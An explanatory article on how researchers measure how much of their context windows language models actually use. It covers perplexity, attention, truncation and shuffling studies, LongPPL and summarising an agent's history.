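# How much of their context language models actually use, and how it is measured

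## What is a context window, and what counts as using it?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its context window is the most text it can take in at once, counting both what the user supplies and what the model writes in reply. The leading models of late 2026 have windows of about a million tokens, where a token is a word or part of one.

The context window limits how much text a model accepts, but does not measure how much it uses. A model can accept a 700-page contract and give the same answer it would have given with 600 of those pages missing. A model that used every clause could have the same advertised window. Researchers measure use in several ways. They delete distant text and see how much worse the predictions get, trace where the model's attention goes, restrict that attention to a few tokens, or lengthen the input until the model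 starts failing tests. Their results are hard to compare without defining some terms, partly because "effective context" refers to several quantities that can differ more than fortyfold on a single input.

### Tokens, prediction and loss

A separate program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model receives it. A token can be a whole word, part of a longer word, a single character or a punctuation mark. Every token comes from a fixed list called the vocabulary, which has about 262,000 entries in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*. Google's guide *Understand and count tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens equal about 60 to 80 English words, so a million-token window holds roughly 600,000 to 800,000 words. The ratio depends on the tokenizer and the text, and two documents with the same word count can fill different amounts of a window, which is why researchers count in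 tokens.

Given the tokens so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To write, it picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats. To evaluate a model, researchers run it over existing text and check the probability p it gave, at each position, to the token that came next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, −ln p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

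Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The losses are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39, which average 1.39, so the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Suppose the fourth token is a surname that appeared once before, thousands of tokens earlier, and a researcher deletes that earlier text. The probability of the surname drops from 1/4 to 1/64, while the other three probabilities stay at 1/4. The average loss rises to 2.08 and the perplexity doubles to 8, so the model was clearly using the distant text. But if the same surname is in a passage of 1,000 tokens and the other 999 predictions are unaffected, the deletion raises the average loss by less than 0.003 and the perplexity by about 0.3 percent. Average loss is therefore an insensitive measure of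 context use, because it can barely change even when distant text is essential to one prediction.

### Attention

In most current models the operation that carries information from earlier tokens to the present one is attention. At each position the model holds a vector, a list of numbers standing for the token there and whatever the model has gathered about it. From that vector it computes three more: a query, a key and a value. To update the current position, it compares the query there with the key at each earlier position (and its own), multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the square root of the vectors' length. The result is a score, s, for each position. A function named softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

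$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

The weight a_j for each position j is e raised to the power of that position's score, divided by the sum of these powers over all positions. The output is the weighted average of the value vectors, the sum of a_j times v_j over all positions. If three positions score 2, 1 and 0, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Attention weights sum to one, so giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others. No weight is exactly zero, because softmax computes the weights from powers of e, which are always positive. In a model with full attention, even the first of a million tokens gets some weight. Context use therefore can't be defined as the number of tokens with nonzero weight, because that would always be the whole input, even if the output hardly depended on it.

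Each such attention operation is called a head. A layer runs many heads, each with its own way of computing queries, keys and values, so one head might give most weight to the previous word while another gives it to an earlier mention of the same name. The layer combines the heads' outputs, processes each position separately, and passes the result to the next layer. In the upper layers of Gemma 4 31B, which has 60, the vector at each position already contains information from other positions, so a large weight on a nearby token may be bringing in content from far away.

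Some layers cannot look at the whole input. Gemma 4 31B has a sliding window of 1,024 tokens, and layers restricted to that window give no weight to older tokens. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, points out that occasional global layers can restore lookup over the full sequence. The restriction is meant to reduce computation. Full attention compares every position with every earlier one, and by Raschka's estimate, going from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens roughly quadruples the number of scores to compute in each layer.

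### Four numbers that all go by "context length"

The configured maximum is the longest sequence that a particular installation of a model will process, and an operator can change it. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book of measurements on open models, Verma (2026) tried to start Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a maximum of 32,000 tokens. The launch failed for lack of memory, and the serving software estimated that only about 12,208 tokens would fit. Verma got the same model running by lowering the maximum to 30,000 and letting the software hold 92 percent of the device's memory.

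The training length is the length of the sequences a model was trained on. Engineers split or pack text into these sequences before training, and when the model learns to predict a token, it has no access to text in other sequences. An operator can raise the configured maximum above the training length, and the model will then run at positions that did not occur in its training. Raschka warns that it may find and combine information poorly at those positions. He adds that even within the training length, exposure does not guarantee that the model learns to use every position equally well.

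The nominal window is the figure the maker advertises:

- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. The remaining 128,000 is exactly the cap on output.
- Gemini 4 Carbon, from Google, has a single limit of 1,048,576 tokens (two to the twentieth power) that input and output share, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Its siblings Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon have the same limit.
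- Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a million tokens, with up to 128,000 of output. For the newer Claude Fable 5.2, the profile by an independent tester, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, also has a million.
- Gemma 4 31B, the downloadable model, accepts up to 256,000.

These figures do little to distinguish models. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same million-token window for Claude Haiku 5.5, which the company recommends for high-volume jobs such as sorting and extracting, and Fable 5.1, its model for the most demanding reasoning. Haiku 5.5 costs as little as a hundredth as much per input token. The two probably differ in how well they use a million tokens, but window size doesn't measure that.

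The last quantity is the length of the actual request, which is usually far below the window. It includes the user's question, standing instructions from the developer, the conversation so far, any documents or search results, and the reply as it grows. In Raschka's example, an application that reserves 1,500 tokens of an 8,192-token window for the answer has 6,692 left for everything else. If a request runs over, the system may reject it, summarise the older material, or drop the oldest tokens without telling anyone. If it drops them, the model may never receive the opening of a document, and the resulting failure can look like inattention.

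### Reach, amount used and reliable length

The four numbers don't measure what the model did with the text. Effective context is the part of the input that a model uses, and the term covers three measurable quantities. Reach is how many tokens back text can be and still affect the output. Amount used is how many input tokens the model needs to keep its output nearly as good as with the full input. Reliable length is the longest input at which the model still meets a stated score on a stated task.

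Take an input of 10,000 tokens. Suppose that in producing its next token the model draws on the last 200 tokens and on one name, a single token, that stands 9,000 tokens back. Nothing else in the input makes any difference. The reach is 9,000 and the amount used is 201. Dividing either by a total gives the share used, and the answer depends heavily on which total:

| Quantity | Tokens | Share of the 10,000-token input | Share of a million-token window |
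|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 9,000 | 90% | 0.9% |
| Amount used | 201 | 2% | 0.02% |
| Reliable length | one input cannot settle it | – | – |

So a report that this model "uses 90 percent of its context" and a report that it "uses 2 percent" could both be accurate. The figures differ because reach includes the 8,799 unused tokens between the name and the recent text. An experimenter who deletes everything older than some cut-off measures reach, because the cut-off must be at least 9,000 tokens back to keep the name. An experimenter who can keep any tokens, wherever they are, needs only 201 and so measures amount used. Attention distance, the average number of tokens back that the attention weights point, would give a third figure, about 145 if the model spread its weight evenly over the 201 tokens.

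Reach and amount used also depend on a tolerance. Softmax never assigns a weight of exactly zero, so "still affects" and "nearly as good" both need a cut-off. If the name matters to one prediction in a thousand, as in the surname calculation, deleting it raises perplexity by about 0.3 percent. A researcher who treats any rise under 1 percent as noise will put both the reach and the amount used at 200, and the name's effect will not appear in the results.

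Neither reach nor amount used determines whether the model would pass a test. If the question at the end of the 10,000 tokens asks for the name, the model might get it right. If it asks how the person with that name is related to someone who appears 5,000 tokens back, in text the model is not using, a reach of 9,000 does not help. The model can also reason badly from the right tokens. Measuring reliable length requires many inputs at several lengths, with a task and a score threshold fixed beforehand. Verma calls this length "effective context" and defines it as the longest length tested at which the score stays at or above the threshold, so a model's effective context depends on the task and threshold. Raschka also uses the term for the range over which a model can reliably find and use information for a particular task. Other researchers use it to mean reach or amount used, so a figure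 for effective context is close to meaningless unless its author explains the measurement.

Using only a small share of the context is not necessarily a fault. In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) assembled 6,550 questions about long documents and marked the evidence for each, meaning the part of the input needed to answer it. The median input was 103,000 tokens long, and the median share marked as evidence was 0.66 percent, even though the marking often included the whole paragraph or table around the relevant words. A model that used only that evidence could, in principle, answer correctly. A model that used the same number of tokens from the wrong part of the input would answer incorrectly, so the number of tokens used doesn't show whether a model used the right ones.

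## How much worse do predictions get when distant text is removed or scrambled?

The oldest way to measure context use requires only a model, some existing text and the loss. A researcher chooses the tokens to predict, gives the model only the n tokens before each of them, and averages the loss. Then the researcher raises n and runs the test again. The loss falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly, and the aim is to find the n beyond which extra text makes almost no difference. Cutting the input at n costs

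$$\Delta(n) = L(n) - L(\text{full})$$

where L(n) is the average loss with n tokens of context and L(full) is the average loss with all of it. The cut multiplies perplexity by e^Δ(n), so a Δ of 0.01 means a rise of about 1 percent. The smallest n that keeps the rise within a chosen tolerance is the model's reach at that tolerance.

To find out what the model was getting from the distant text, which truncation does not show, researchers keep the length fixed and alter the distant part. They shuffle its words, replace it with text from elsewhere, or drop words of one kind. If replacement raises the loss but shuffling does not, the model was using which words were there but not their order.

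### Recurrent networks and the 200-token figure

Before transformers, which use attention as their main operation, many language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM is a recurrent network, meaning it reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size list of numbers called its state. A plain LSTM has no attention, so it can use a distant word only if information about that word remains in its state through every later update.

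Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, ran the truncation test on LSTMs using Wall Street Journal articles (the Penn Treebank) and Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2), with n ranging from 5 to 1,000. Perplexity came within 1 percent of its full-context value at about 150 tokens on the news articles and 250 on Wikipedia, which they summarized with the round figure of 200. Changing the model's size or training settings changed the perplexity but not the shape of the curve.

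The figure is an average over words that differ widely in how much context helps predict them. Context more than 50 tokens back did not improve predictions of words that appeared at least 800 times in the training text. Predicting rarer words well took more than 200 tokens of context. For determiners such as "the", the last 10 tokens were enough.

The scrambling tests used a fixed context of 300 tokens. Shuffling a 20-token span raised the loss a lot when the span was among the most recent 20 tokens and far less when it was further back. Shuffling all the text more than 50 tokens back had no effect, but replacing it with random training text raised the loss, so the LSTM was still using the identity of those distant words.

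The model hardly copied words from the distant text. For words whose only earlier occurrence lay more than 50 tokens back, deleting just those occurrences raised perplexity by 2 percent, while deleting all the distant text raised it by 12 percent. Most of the benefit of the distant text therefore came from its general subject. The pattern reversed for words that also occurred within the last 50 tokens. Deleting the word itself raised their perplexity by almost 9 percent, and deleting all the distant text raised it by about 3.5 percent.

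### Transformers reading 8,000 tokens

Attention removes the LSTM's bottleneck, because a transformer can attend directly to any earlier token that its layers have access to. By 2021 some transformers accepted 8,000 tokens. Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, examined one of the best of them, the Routing Transformer. Its top two layers could attend to related tokens anywhere in the input, and its other 20 layers only to nearby ones. They compared it with a Local Transformer, in which every attention head could attend only to the previous 256 tokens, though information could still travel about 5,000 tokens by passing from layer to layer.

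The test text came from PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919. The team scored about 220,000 tokens, in groups of ten near the end of long inputs. The Routing Transformer's perplexity stopped improving beyond about 2,000 tokens of context, and the Local Transformer's beyond about 1,000.

Some tokens did gain from text further back:

- If a token had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, as a minor character's name might, its perplexity under the Routing Transformer kept falling all the way to 8,000.
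- When the tokenizer had split a word into pieces, the pieces after the first gained until about 5,000.
- Rare tokens improved slightly, from a perplexity of about 1,200 to 1,180, and then got worse again as the input grew past 5,000.

In one unusual case, a book's "Chapter IV" heading came 2,300 tokens before its "Chapter V" heading. The model had been counting chapters, so when the team changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the later chapter's number rose by more than 10, which means that its probability fell more than 20,000-fold.

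Shuffling or replacing the most distant 6,000 of the 8,000 tokens did not notably change overall perplexity. Shuffled distant text gave slightly lower perplexity than intact text.

Sun and colleagues then tested whole passages instead of single tokens. They pasted a copy of the target sequence into the earlier text, which should make the target trivial to predict. It did when the copy was within 512 tokens, but both models lost the benefit when the copy was more than 2,000 tokens back. They also asked the models to pick the true next 128 tokens of a book from six candidates. Context beyond 2,000 tokens did not improve accuracy, and the Routing Transformer did no better than the Local one. The Routing Transformer may have used distant text unusually poorly because only two of its layers could attend to the whole input, so the result may not apply to models with full attention in many layers.

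### Why retraining changes what is measured

A model can do badly on scrambled text because it has lost information it was using, or because the text is unlike anything in its training. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledged this and called their measured losses upper bounds. They illustrated the problem by comparing their LSTM with one that Chelba and colleagues had trained on 13-token contexts from the start. Cutting the first LSTM's context to 13 tokens raised its perplexity by 25 percent, while the second had a perplexity only about 8 percent above that of a model with unlimited context. The teams' training also differed in other ways, but much of the 25 percent probably came from the mismatch between training and test contexts.

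Unfamiliar input usually raises the loss, so the mismatch between training and test input mostly casts doubt on findings that distant text matters. The mismatch is a poor explanation when scrambling doesn't raise the loss, as when text more than 50 tokens back is scrambled for the LSTM.

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, removed the mismatch between training and test text by training a new model for each kind of damage and testing it on text damaged the same way. They wanted to measure usable information, meaning how much a given type of model can use the text to improve its predictions. Their example of unusable information is a hashed password. The hash almost determines the password, but no known practical program can recover the password from it, so having the hash in the context does not help.

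All their models had the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI transformer, and learned from about 100 million words of Wikipedia. One model saw up to 512 tokens of ordinary text. Another saw the same text with the 512 tokens before it. The rest also saw those 512 older tokens, but in damaged form. The share of usable information that the damage removed is

$$A = \frac{L_{\text{damaged}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

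where the three losses come from three separately trained models. If the loss is 3.04 without the older text, 3.00 with it and 3.01 with a damaged version, the damage removed 25 percent. O'Connor and Andreas calculated the share separately for the first 256 tokens after the damaged stretch and for the 256 after those, for which the damaged text was further away.

| What happened to the 512 older tokens | Removed, first 256 tokens | Removed, next 256 tokens |
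|---|---|---|
| All words shuffled | 41% | 84% |
| Replaced by the 512 tokens before them in the same document | 55% | 69% |
| Groups of three words shuffled across the whole stretch | 31% | 50% |
| Words shuffled within each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Only names and quantities kept | 39% | 31% |
| Order of sentences shuffled | 17% | 14% |
| Only nouns kept | 20% | below zero |

Fully shuffling the distant text removed most of its value, so order did matter at a distance, but mainly the order within small groups of words. Putting the sentences in a different order made predictions only slightly worse. Replacing the text with an earlier part of the same article made them much worse, so the model was getting more than the topic from the older text. The entry below zero means that the model predicted better from the nouns alone than from the full text. In theory that is impossible, since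 a model can always ignore the extra words. O'Connor and Andreas suspect that deleting words reduced overfitting, the tendency to memorise details of the training text that don't recur elsewhere.

The percentages in the table are shares of the improvement from extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens, which lowered perplexity by only about 4 percent. Even the 84 percent in the table therefore corresponds to a difference of about 3 percent in perplexity.

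The pair then damaged the text only at test time, as the LSTM study had. Shuffling within or among groups of three words had similar effects under both procedures, but deleting whole classes of words removed little usable information from retrained models and substantially hurt the ordinary model. Test-time damage shows what a finished model depends on, including how much it depends on the text looking normal, while retraining shows what a model of that design could get from damaged text if it had learned from similar text. Test-time damage is therefore more relevant to how much of its input an existing model uses, despite the mismatch between training and test text. It is also the only practical procedure for large models, since this study took roughly 100 training runs on a small one.

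### Averages that hide rare tokens, and targets that change

The chapter numbers, like the surname in the earlier example, have little effect on an average. Kim (2026), in *Polynomial Context-Truncation Sensitivity in Autoregressive Language Models*, demonstrates this more cleanly with small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. With inputs of 1,024 tokens, keeping only the last 512 gave a perplexity within 3 percent of the full-context value. Kim then hid a number in inputs of up to 4,096 tokens and asked a somewhat larger model from the family for the number. The model answered correctly at least 98 percent of the time with the full input, but its accuracy was near zero when the number had been cut from the input.

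For the same reason, a low average perplexity on long documents is weak evidence that a model can use them. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that Llama 2, a Meta model with a context window of only 4,096 tokens, scored about as well on this measure as models with far longer windows. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes a modified version called LongPPL, which computes perplexity only over tokens that depend on the context. LongPPL scores do correlate with performance on long-document tasks.

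The scored tokens also have to be the same at every context length, because some passages are harder to predict than others and a change of targets can change the loss by itself. Khandelwal and colleagues skipped words with fewer than n tokens before them, so their set of targets shrank slightly as n grew. Scoring the same tokens near the end of every input avoids this, but the loss there can be distorted for other reasons. The Routing Transformer's loss on its last 20 or so tokens grew with input length because of a fault in its clustering layers. This increase could have been mistaken for harm from long context. Sun and colleagues left the last 40 tokens out of every test.

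Truncation has another weakness: it changes the positions of the remaining tokens and creates an artificial beginning. *Learning from Context* (2026) recommends shuffling as a check because it keeps the length the same. Kim tested the effect of position by letting the retained tokens keep their original position numbers. The results hardly changed, but the test covered only the smallest model.

### Repetitions on newer models

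The early plateaus have not held up. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, repeated the truncation test on six books from PG-19, the same collection in which the Routing Transformer had stopped improving at 2,000 tokens. Their models had windows of 100,000 tokens or more. For one of them, Yi-6B-200K, this is the average loss at each context length (the team labels it perplexity, but their formula leaves out the exponential):

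| Context (tokens) | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 2.105 | 2.078 | 2.055 | 2.037 | 2.024 | 2.015 |

The total drop of 0.09 means perplexity fell by about 9 percent. Each doubling helped less than the one before, and the last lowered perplexity by 0.9 percent. If 64,000 tokens is treated as the full context, the 1 percent rule from the LSTM study therefore gives a reach of about 32,000 tokens, 160 times the LSTM's. This is probably an underestimate, because the last doubling changed nothing for about a quarter of the tokens, and including them makes the gain look smaller than it was for the rest. Those tokens were most likely too near the start of a book to have 32,000 tokens before them.

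When the input grew from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, 53 percent of tokens became easier to predict and 44 percent became harder. Predictions improved most for nouns, adjectives, the first tokens of words, and phrases that the added text repeated. Hu and colleagues also found that the models grew more confident with longer input whether or not they were right, and they suspect that this explains part of the drop in loss.

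Part of the fall in perplexity may not come from the content of the distant text. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, gave Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B sequences of random tokens, in which earlier tokens carry no information about later ones. Perplexity still fell as the context grew, at a rate comparable to that for real text. A truncation curve with no control for this can therefore make a model appear to use information from context that contains none.

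Barenholtz's remedy is to subtract the effect of shuffled text. In each of 449 documents, he scored the same 30 tokens with between 0 and 1,024 tokens of context, first intact and then with all the context shuffled. He measured how much each added token lowered perplexity in both cases. The difference is the benefit of having the words in order. On the random sequences, it was close to zero. On real text, it stayed positive out to about 1,000 tokens in all ten collections, which spanned six language families and both speech and writing. The benefit was roughly inversely proportional to distance, so a token 1,000 places back helped about a tenth as much as one 100 places back. But there are ten times as many tokens between 100 and 1,000 as between 10 and 100, so the two ranges contributed about equally.

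Word order matters further back for the newer models than for the LSTM, where it stopped mattering at 50 tokens. But as in O'Connor and Andreas, the order that matters is mostly within sentences. When Barenholtz shuffled whole sentences more than about 100 tokens back and left each one intact, predictions got almost no worse. Nearly all the long-range benefit came from the content of individual sentences. When he deleted sentences one at a time, about 90 percent of deletions among the most recent 32 tokens made the prediction worse. Beyond 500 tokens, the figure was 55 to 60 percent, not far above chance.

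Kim measured how much a model's next-token probabilities change when it is given only the last w tokens, which is a more sensitive measure than the loss. The change is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on classic books, the change shrank in proportion to w^−0.44, so each doubling of the window removed about a quarter of the remaining change. On program code it shrank more slowly, with an exponent of −0.38. With inputs of 16,500 tokens, the same pattern continued up to a window of 8,192 tokens, the largest Kim tried.

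A curve like that has no natural stopping point, so any single figure for reach depends heavily on the tolerance. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) similarly found the loss still falling at about 10,000 characters of context. All these repetitions used open models with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the leading models of 2026 may reach further.

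### Wiping a model's memory partway through

Rerunning a model on a shortened text differs from deleting its stored vectors for the older text, because the vectors for recent tokens normally carry information from older ones. Kim points out that when a researcher feeds in only the last 500 tokens, the model recomputes those vectors without the older text. Deleting the old vectors would not remove their influence on the recent ones.

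Some models process long inputs in segments and carry stored keys and values from one segment to the next. A researcher can erase all of this memory partway through an input and measure how long the loss stays above that of an uninterrupted run. Yi, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Whole-Piece Training for Symbolic Music Language Models via Full-Horizon Compressed Recurrence*, using transformers trained on piano performances. They encoded each performance as up to 32,768 tokens for notes, timing and loudness, which the models read 1,024 at a time. They erased the memory after about 8,000 tokens and measured the extra loss in 22 evenly spaced windows over the rest of the piece.

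Erasing the memory of the model that kept its complete history in every layer raised its loss by 0.0248 on average, about 2.5 percent in perplexity, and the effect lasted for many windows. Another version kept the complete history only in its lowest layer and a shorter stretch in the others. With its memory intact, its perplexity was slightly better than the full model's, 5.96 against 5.98. But erasing its memory raised its loss by only 0.0097 on average, and the effect faded sooner. As with the hidden number, average perplexity did not reveal how much less this version depended on old text.

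Yi and colleagues also tried to save memory by keeping the complete history in every layer but storing 2 sets of keys and values per token instead of 16. This cut peak training memory from 15.5 to 5.5 gigabytes. Perplexity was 6.01, and the average extra loss after a reset was 0.0312, higher than for the full model. They warn against taking the higher extra loss as a sign of better memory, since it could just mean that the model relies more on what it has stored.

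The reset also creates a mismatch with training. In training, the models had an empty memory only at the start of a piece, so some of the jump in loss right after the reset may come from meeting the middle of a piece with nothing before it. The increase that persists is better evidence, because thousands of tokens later the model has rebuilt a recent history and still predicts worse than it would have without the reset. In a separate test on the full model, the team removed only memory older than a set distance. Towards the end of the longest pieces, removing everything more than 16,000 tokens back still raised the loss.

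## How much of a long input is worth using in the first place?

How much a model could gain from using more of a long input depends on the text and the task. Predicting the next word of a government report may require only the sentence so far. Answering a question about the report may require one paragraph from page 40, and checking whether any of its 300 recommendations contradict each other may require all of it. Researchers have estimated the gain for next-token prediction and, more recently, for whole tasks. Most of them used language models to measure it, so their results count text as not worth using if it did not help those models, even if it would have helped a better reader.

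### The shortest context that gives the right token

*Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how few of the most recent tokens a model needs to predict the next one. The minimal context length is the smallest number of recent tokens with which the model ranks the true next token first and gives it a probability at least 0.2 above the runner-up. Suppose the next token is "Geneva". With 32 tokens of context, the model gives "Geneva" a probability of 0.30 and "Paris" 0.35. With 96 tokens, it gives them 0.45 and 0.30, so "Geneva" leads by only 0.15. With 160 tokens, it gives them 0.60 and 0.20, so the minimal context length is 160.

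The team ran three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on six kinds of document. For the long kinds (government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters), the full context was 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. They masked attention to older tokens instead of cutting the text, so every token kept its position number. On long documents they started with 32 visible tokens and added 64 at a time. Between 75 and 80 percent of predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens.

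The number of predictions with a given minimal length fell roughly as a power of that length. In long documents the exponent was between −1.5 and −2, so each doubling of the length cut the number by a factor of about 3 to 4. In short documents the decay was steeper. A power law leaves more predictions that need very long contexts than an exponential decay would. If a quarter of predictions need more than 96 tokens, and the fitted decay holds up to 7,000 tokens, then between 2 and 6 percent need more than 960. The pattern was similar in eight languages, in program code, and in mathematical and medical text. It was also similar when the team lowered the required lead from 0.2 to 0.05.

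A different criterion changed the result much more. Because text often allows several good next words, the team also measured how much context the model needs to reproduce its full-context probability distribution within a set distance, instead of just the right top choice. For Llama-3-8B on government reports, the share of predictions for which 96 tokens were enough fell from 75 to 36 percent. With 64 tokens, it fell from 81 to 45 percent on news and from 78 to 32 percent on Wikipedia. A stricter tolerance spread the required context lengths even more evenly.

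The 75 percent figure also depends on which predictions the team counted. They kept only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently with the full context. This helps avoid mistaking a model's weaknesses for properties of the text, but it removes the hard tokens, where distant text might raise the probability of the true token from 1 percent to 10 percent. The measure also ignores any improvement after a token meets the criterion. If a token's probability is 0.5 with 32 tokens of context and 0.9 with 5,000, its minimal context length is 32, even though the extra text lowers its loss by 0.59.

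### Why the loss keeps falling anyway

The loss reflects all these improvements, and it keeps falling at much greater distances. Scheibner and colleagues followed it over 10,000 characters, or about 2,000 tokens of web text. They measured code length, which is the loss expressed as the number of bits needed to encode the next character with the model's predictions. In 1951, the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of English texts, and took the results to suggest that uncertainty stops falling after about 100 characters. Scheibner and colleagues found that code length was still falling at 10,000 characters in web text and Wikipedia, though it seemed to level off in poems.

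Some of that fall could be an artefact, since Barenholtz found that perplexity can drop with length even on random tokens. So the team also looked for long-range structure without a model, by computing the mutual information between characters a given distance apart, meaning how much knowing one character reduces uncertainty about the other. In web text it was small but still measurable at separations of thousands of characters, and each tenfold increase in distance reduced it by only about a quarter. This does not prove that distant characters depend on each other directly, since an article about chess, for example, uses chess words at both ends because its subject stays the same.

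The two findings are compatible because the loss is an average, which a few tokens can move. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 tokens, 968 have an average loss of 2 and gain nothing from context more than 100 tokens back. Each of the other 32 depends on one earlier passage, and its loss falls from 5 (a probability of 0.7 percent) to 1 (37 percent) once the context includes that passage. Sixteen of the 32 passages lie between 100 and 200 tokens back, and each further doubling of the context takes in half of those that remain.

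| Context (tokens) | Tokens still missing their passage | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 2.096 |
| 200 | 16 | 2.032 |
| 400 | 8 | 2.000 |
| 800 | 4 | 1.984 |
| 1,600 | 2 | 1.976 |

Almost 97 percent of the tokens need no more than 100 tokens of context, but the loss still falls every time the context length doubles. The last improvement in the table comes entirely from 0.2 percent of the tokens.

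Real text is less tidy than the worked example. When Hu and colleagues extended the context of Yi-6B-200K from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, 40 percent of tokens became easier to predict and 35 percent became harder. These many small changes nearly cancelled out. Scheibner and colleagues examined how the model's own uncertainty was distributed across tokens and found two changes as the context grew. The group of tokens that the model could predict almost with certainty became larger, and its uncertainty about all the others fell slightly. Each change accounted for about half of the fall in average uncertainty, so the worked example resembles only about half of what happens.

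### Scoring only the tokens that depend on distant text

On short texts, lower perplexity reliably goes with better task performance, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling*. On long texts, perplexity can mislead, as the worked example shows. Suppose a rival model cannot use anything more than 400 tokens back but has a slightly lower average loss, 1.97 instead of 2, on the 968 tokens that need only nearby text. Given 1,600 tokens of context, the rival's average loss is 1.971 and the first model's is 1.976, so average perplexity ranks the rival as better. But on the eight tokens that depend on passages more than 400 tokens back, the first model has an average loss of 2 and the rival 5, or perplexities of about 7 and 148.

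Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, introduced LongPPL to score only such tokens. Ordinary text has no labels to identify them, so the team used a strong reference model. For each token x, they compared the probability that this model gives with all the earlier text and with only the last K tokens, for instance 64:

$$D(x) = \ln P(x \mid \text{all earlier text}) - \ln P(x \mid \text{last } K \text{ tokens})$$

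They count x as a key token if D is above one threshold and its log probability with all the earlier text is above another. The second condition excludes tokens that stay hard to predict even with all the earlier text. Suppose the thresholds are 2 for D and −1 for the log probability, which corresponds to a probability of 0.37. A token whose probability rises from 0.05 to 0.60 has a D of ln 12, or 2.5, and qualifies. If the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.02, D is higher, at 3.0, but the token fails the second condition. The reference model selects the key tokens once, so every model's LongPPL covers the same ones.

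Fang and colleagues checked the token selection on LongEval, a test in which a model must find the number stored on a named line of a long list. They knew which tokens were the answer because the rest of the reply mostly repeats the question's wording. With Mixtral-8x7B as the reference model, D alone separated answer tokens from the others with 85.6 percent accuracy, and both conditions together with 98.2 percent. In government reports, fewer than 10 percent of tokens had a D above 2, meaning that the distant text made them more than seven times as probable. Ordinary perplexity on these reports had almost no correlation with the models' scores on LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, while LongPPL had a correlation of −0.96, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation.

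LongPPL has two limitations. It does not select tokens that depend on a distant passage if the reference model cannot use that passage, so it misses whatever current models are all bad at. A document may also contain too few key tokens for a reliable average. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that scores for examples with fewer than 10 key tokens were unstable and sometimes extremely large, so its evaluation skips them.

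Studies disagree about which tokens gain from distant text. Hu and colleagues found that the first token of a word gained more than later ones, but Vakilian and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the two groups in minimal context length. The results probably differ because Hu's team counted every change in probability, while Vakilian's counted only tokens that the models already predicted confidently. The role of repetition is clearer. Hu's team measured whether a token gained more when the added text repeated the five-token phrase that the token completes. For Yi-6B-200K, the correlation was 0.53 when the context grew from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens and 0.36 when it grew from 32,000 to 64,000. So some of the gain from distant text probably comes from copying phrases.

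Vakilian and colleagues also tested whether models would do better if they gave distant text more weight. At each step of an answer, they computed the next-token probabilities twice, once from the full input and once from its last 32 tokens. If the two differed enough, they raised the probability of every token that was at least 0.05 more probable with the full input. They tried this with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions about texts, leaving out one combination because the model could not take the longest texts. In all 11 combinations, the answers overlapped more with the reference answers, by 1.2 to 9.6 points out of 100. Because the method adds no information to the input, the models must have already picked up something useful from the distant text and given it too little weight, so for these models part of the low use was a fault.

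### Doing long tasks with a short context

Much of the text in long contexts comes from agents. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly, carries out the actions it requests, such as running a command or opening a file, and adds each result to the next input. This history can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Many agents therefore use compaction, in which the model summarizes the history once it passes a set length and then continues from the summary alone.

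In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) tested how much accuracy agents lose through compaction. They compared agents that kept the full history with agents that compacted it early, for example by writing a summary at 12,000 tokens and never exceeding 16,000. The most useful summaries were not faithful accounts of everything so far, but contained a nearly word-for-word copy of the task, the agent's current activity and next steps, and whatever the remaining work required, including a plan and the conditions for being finished.

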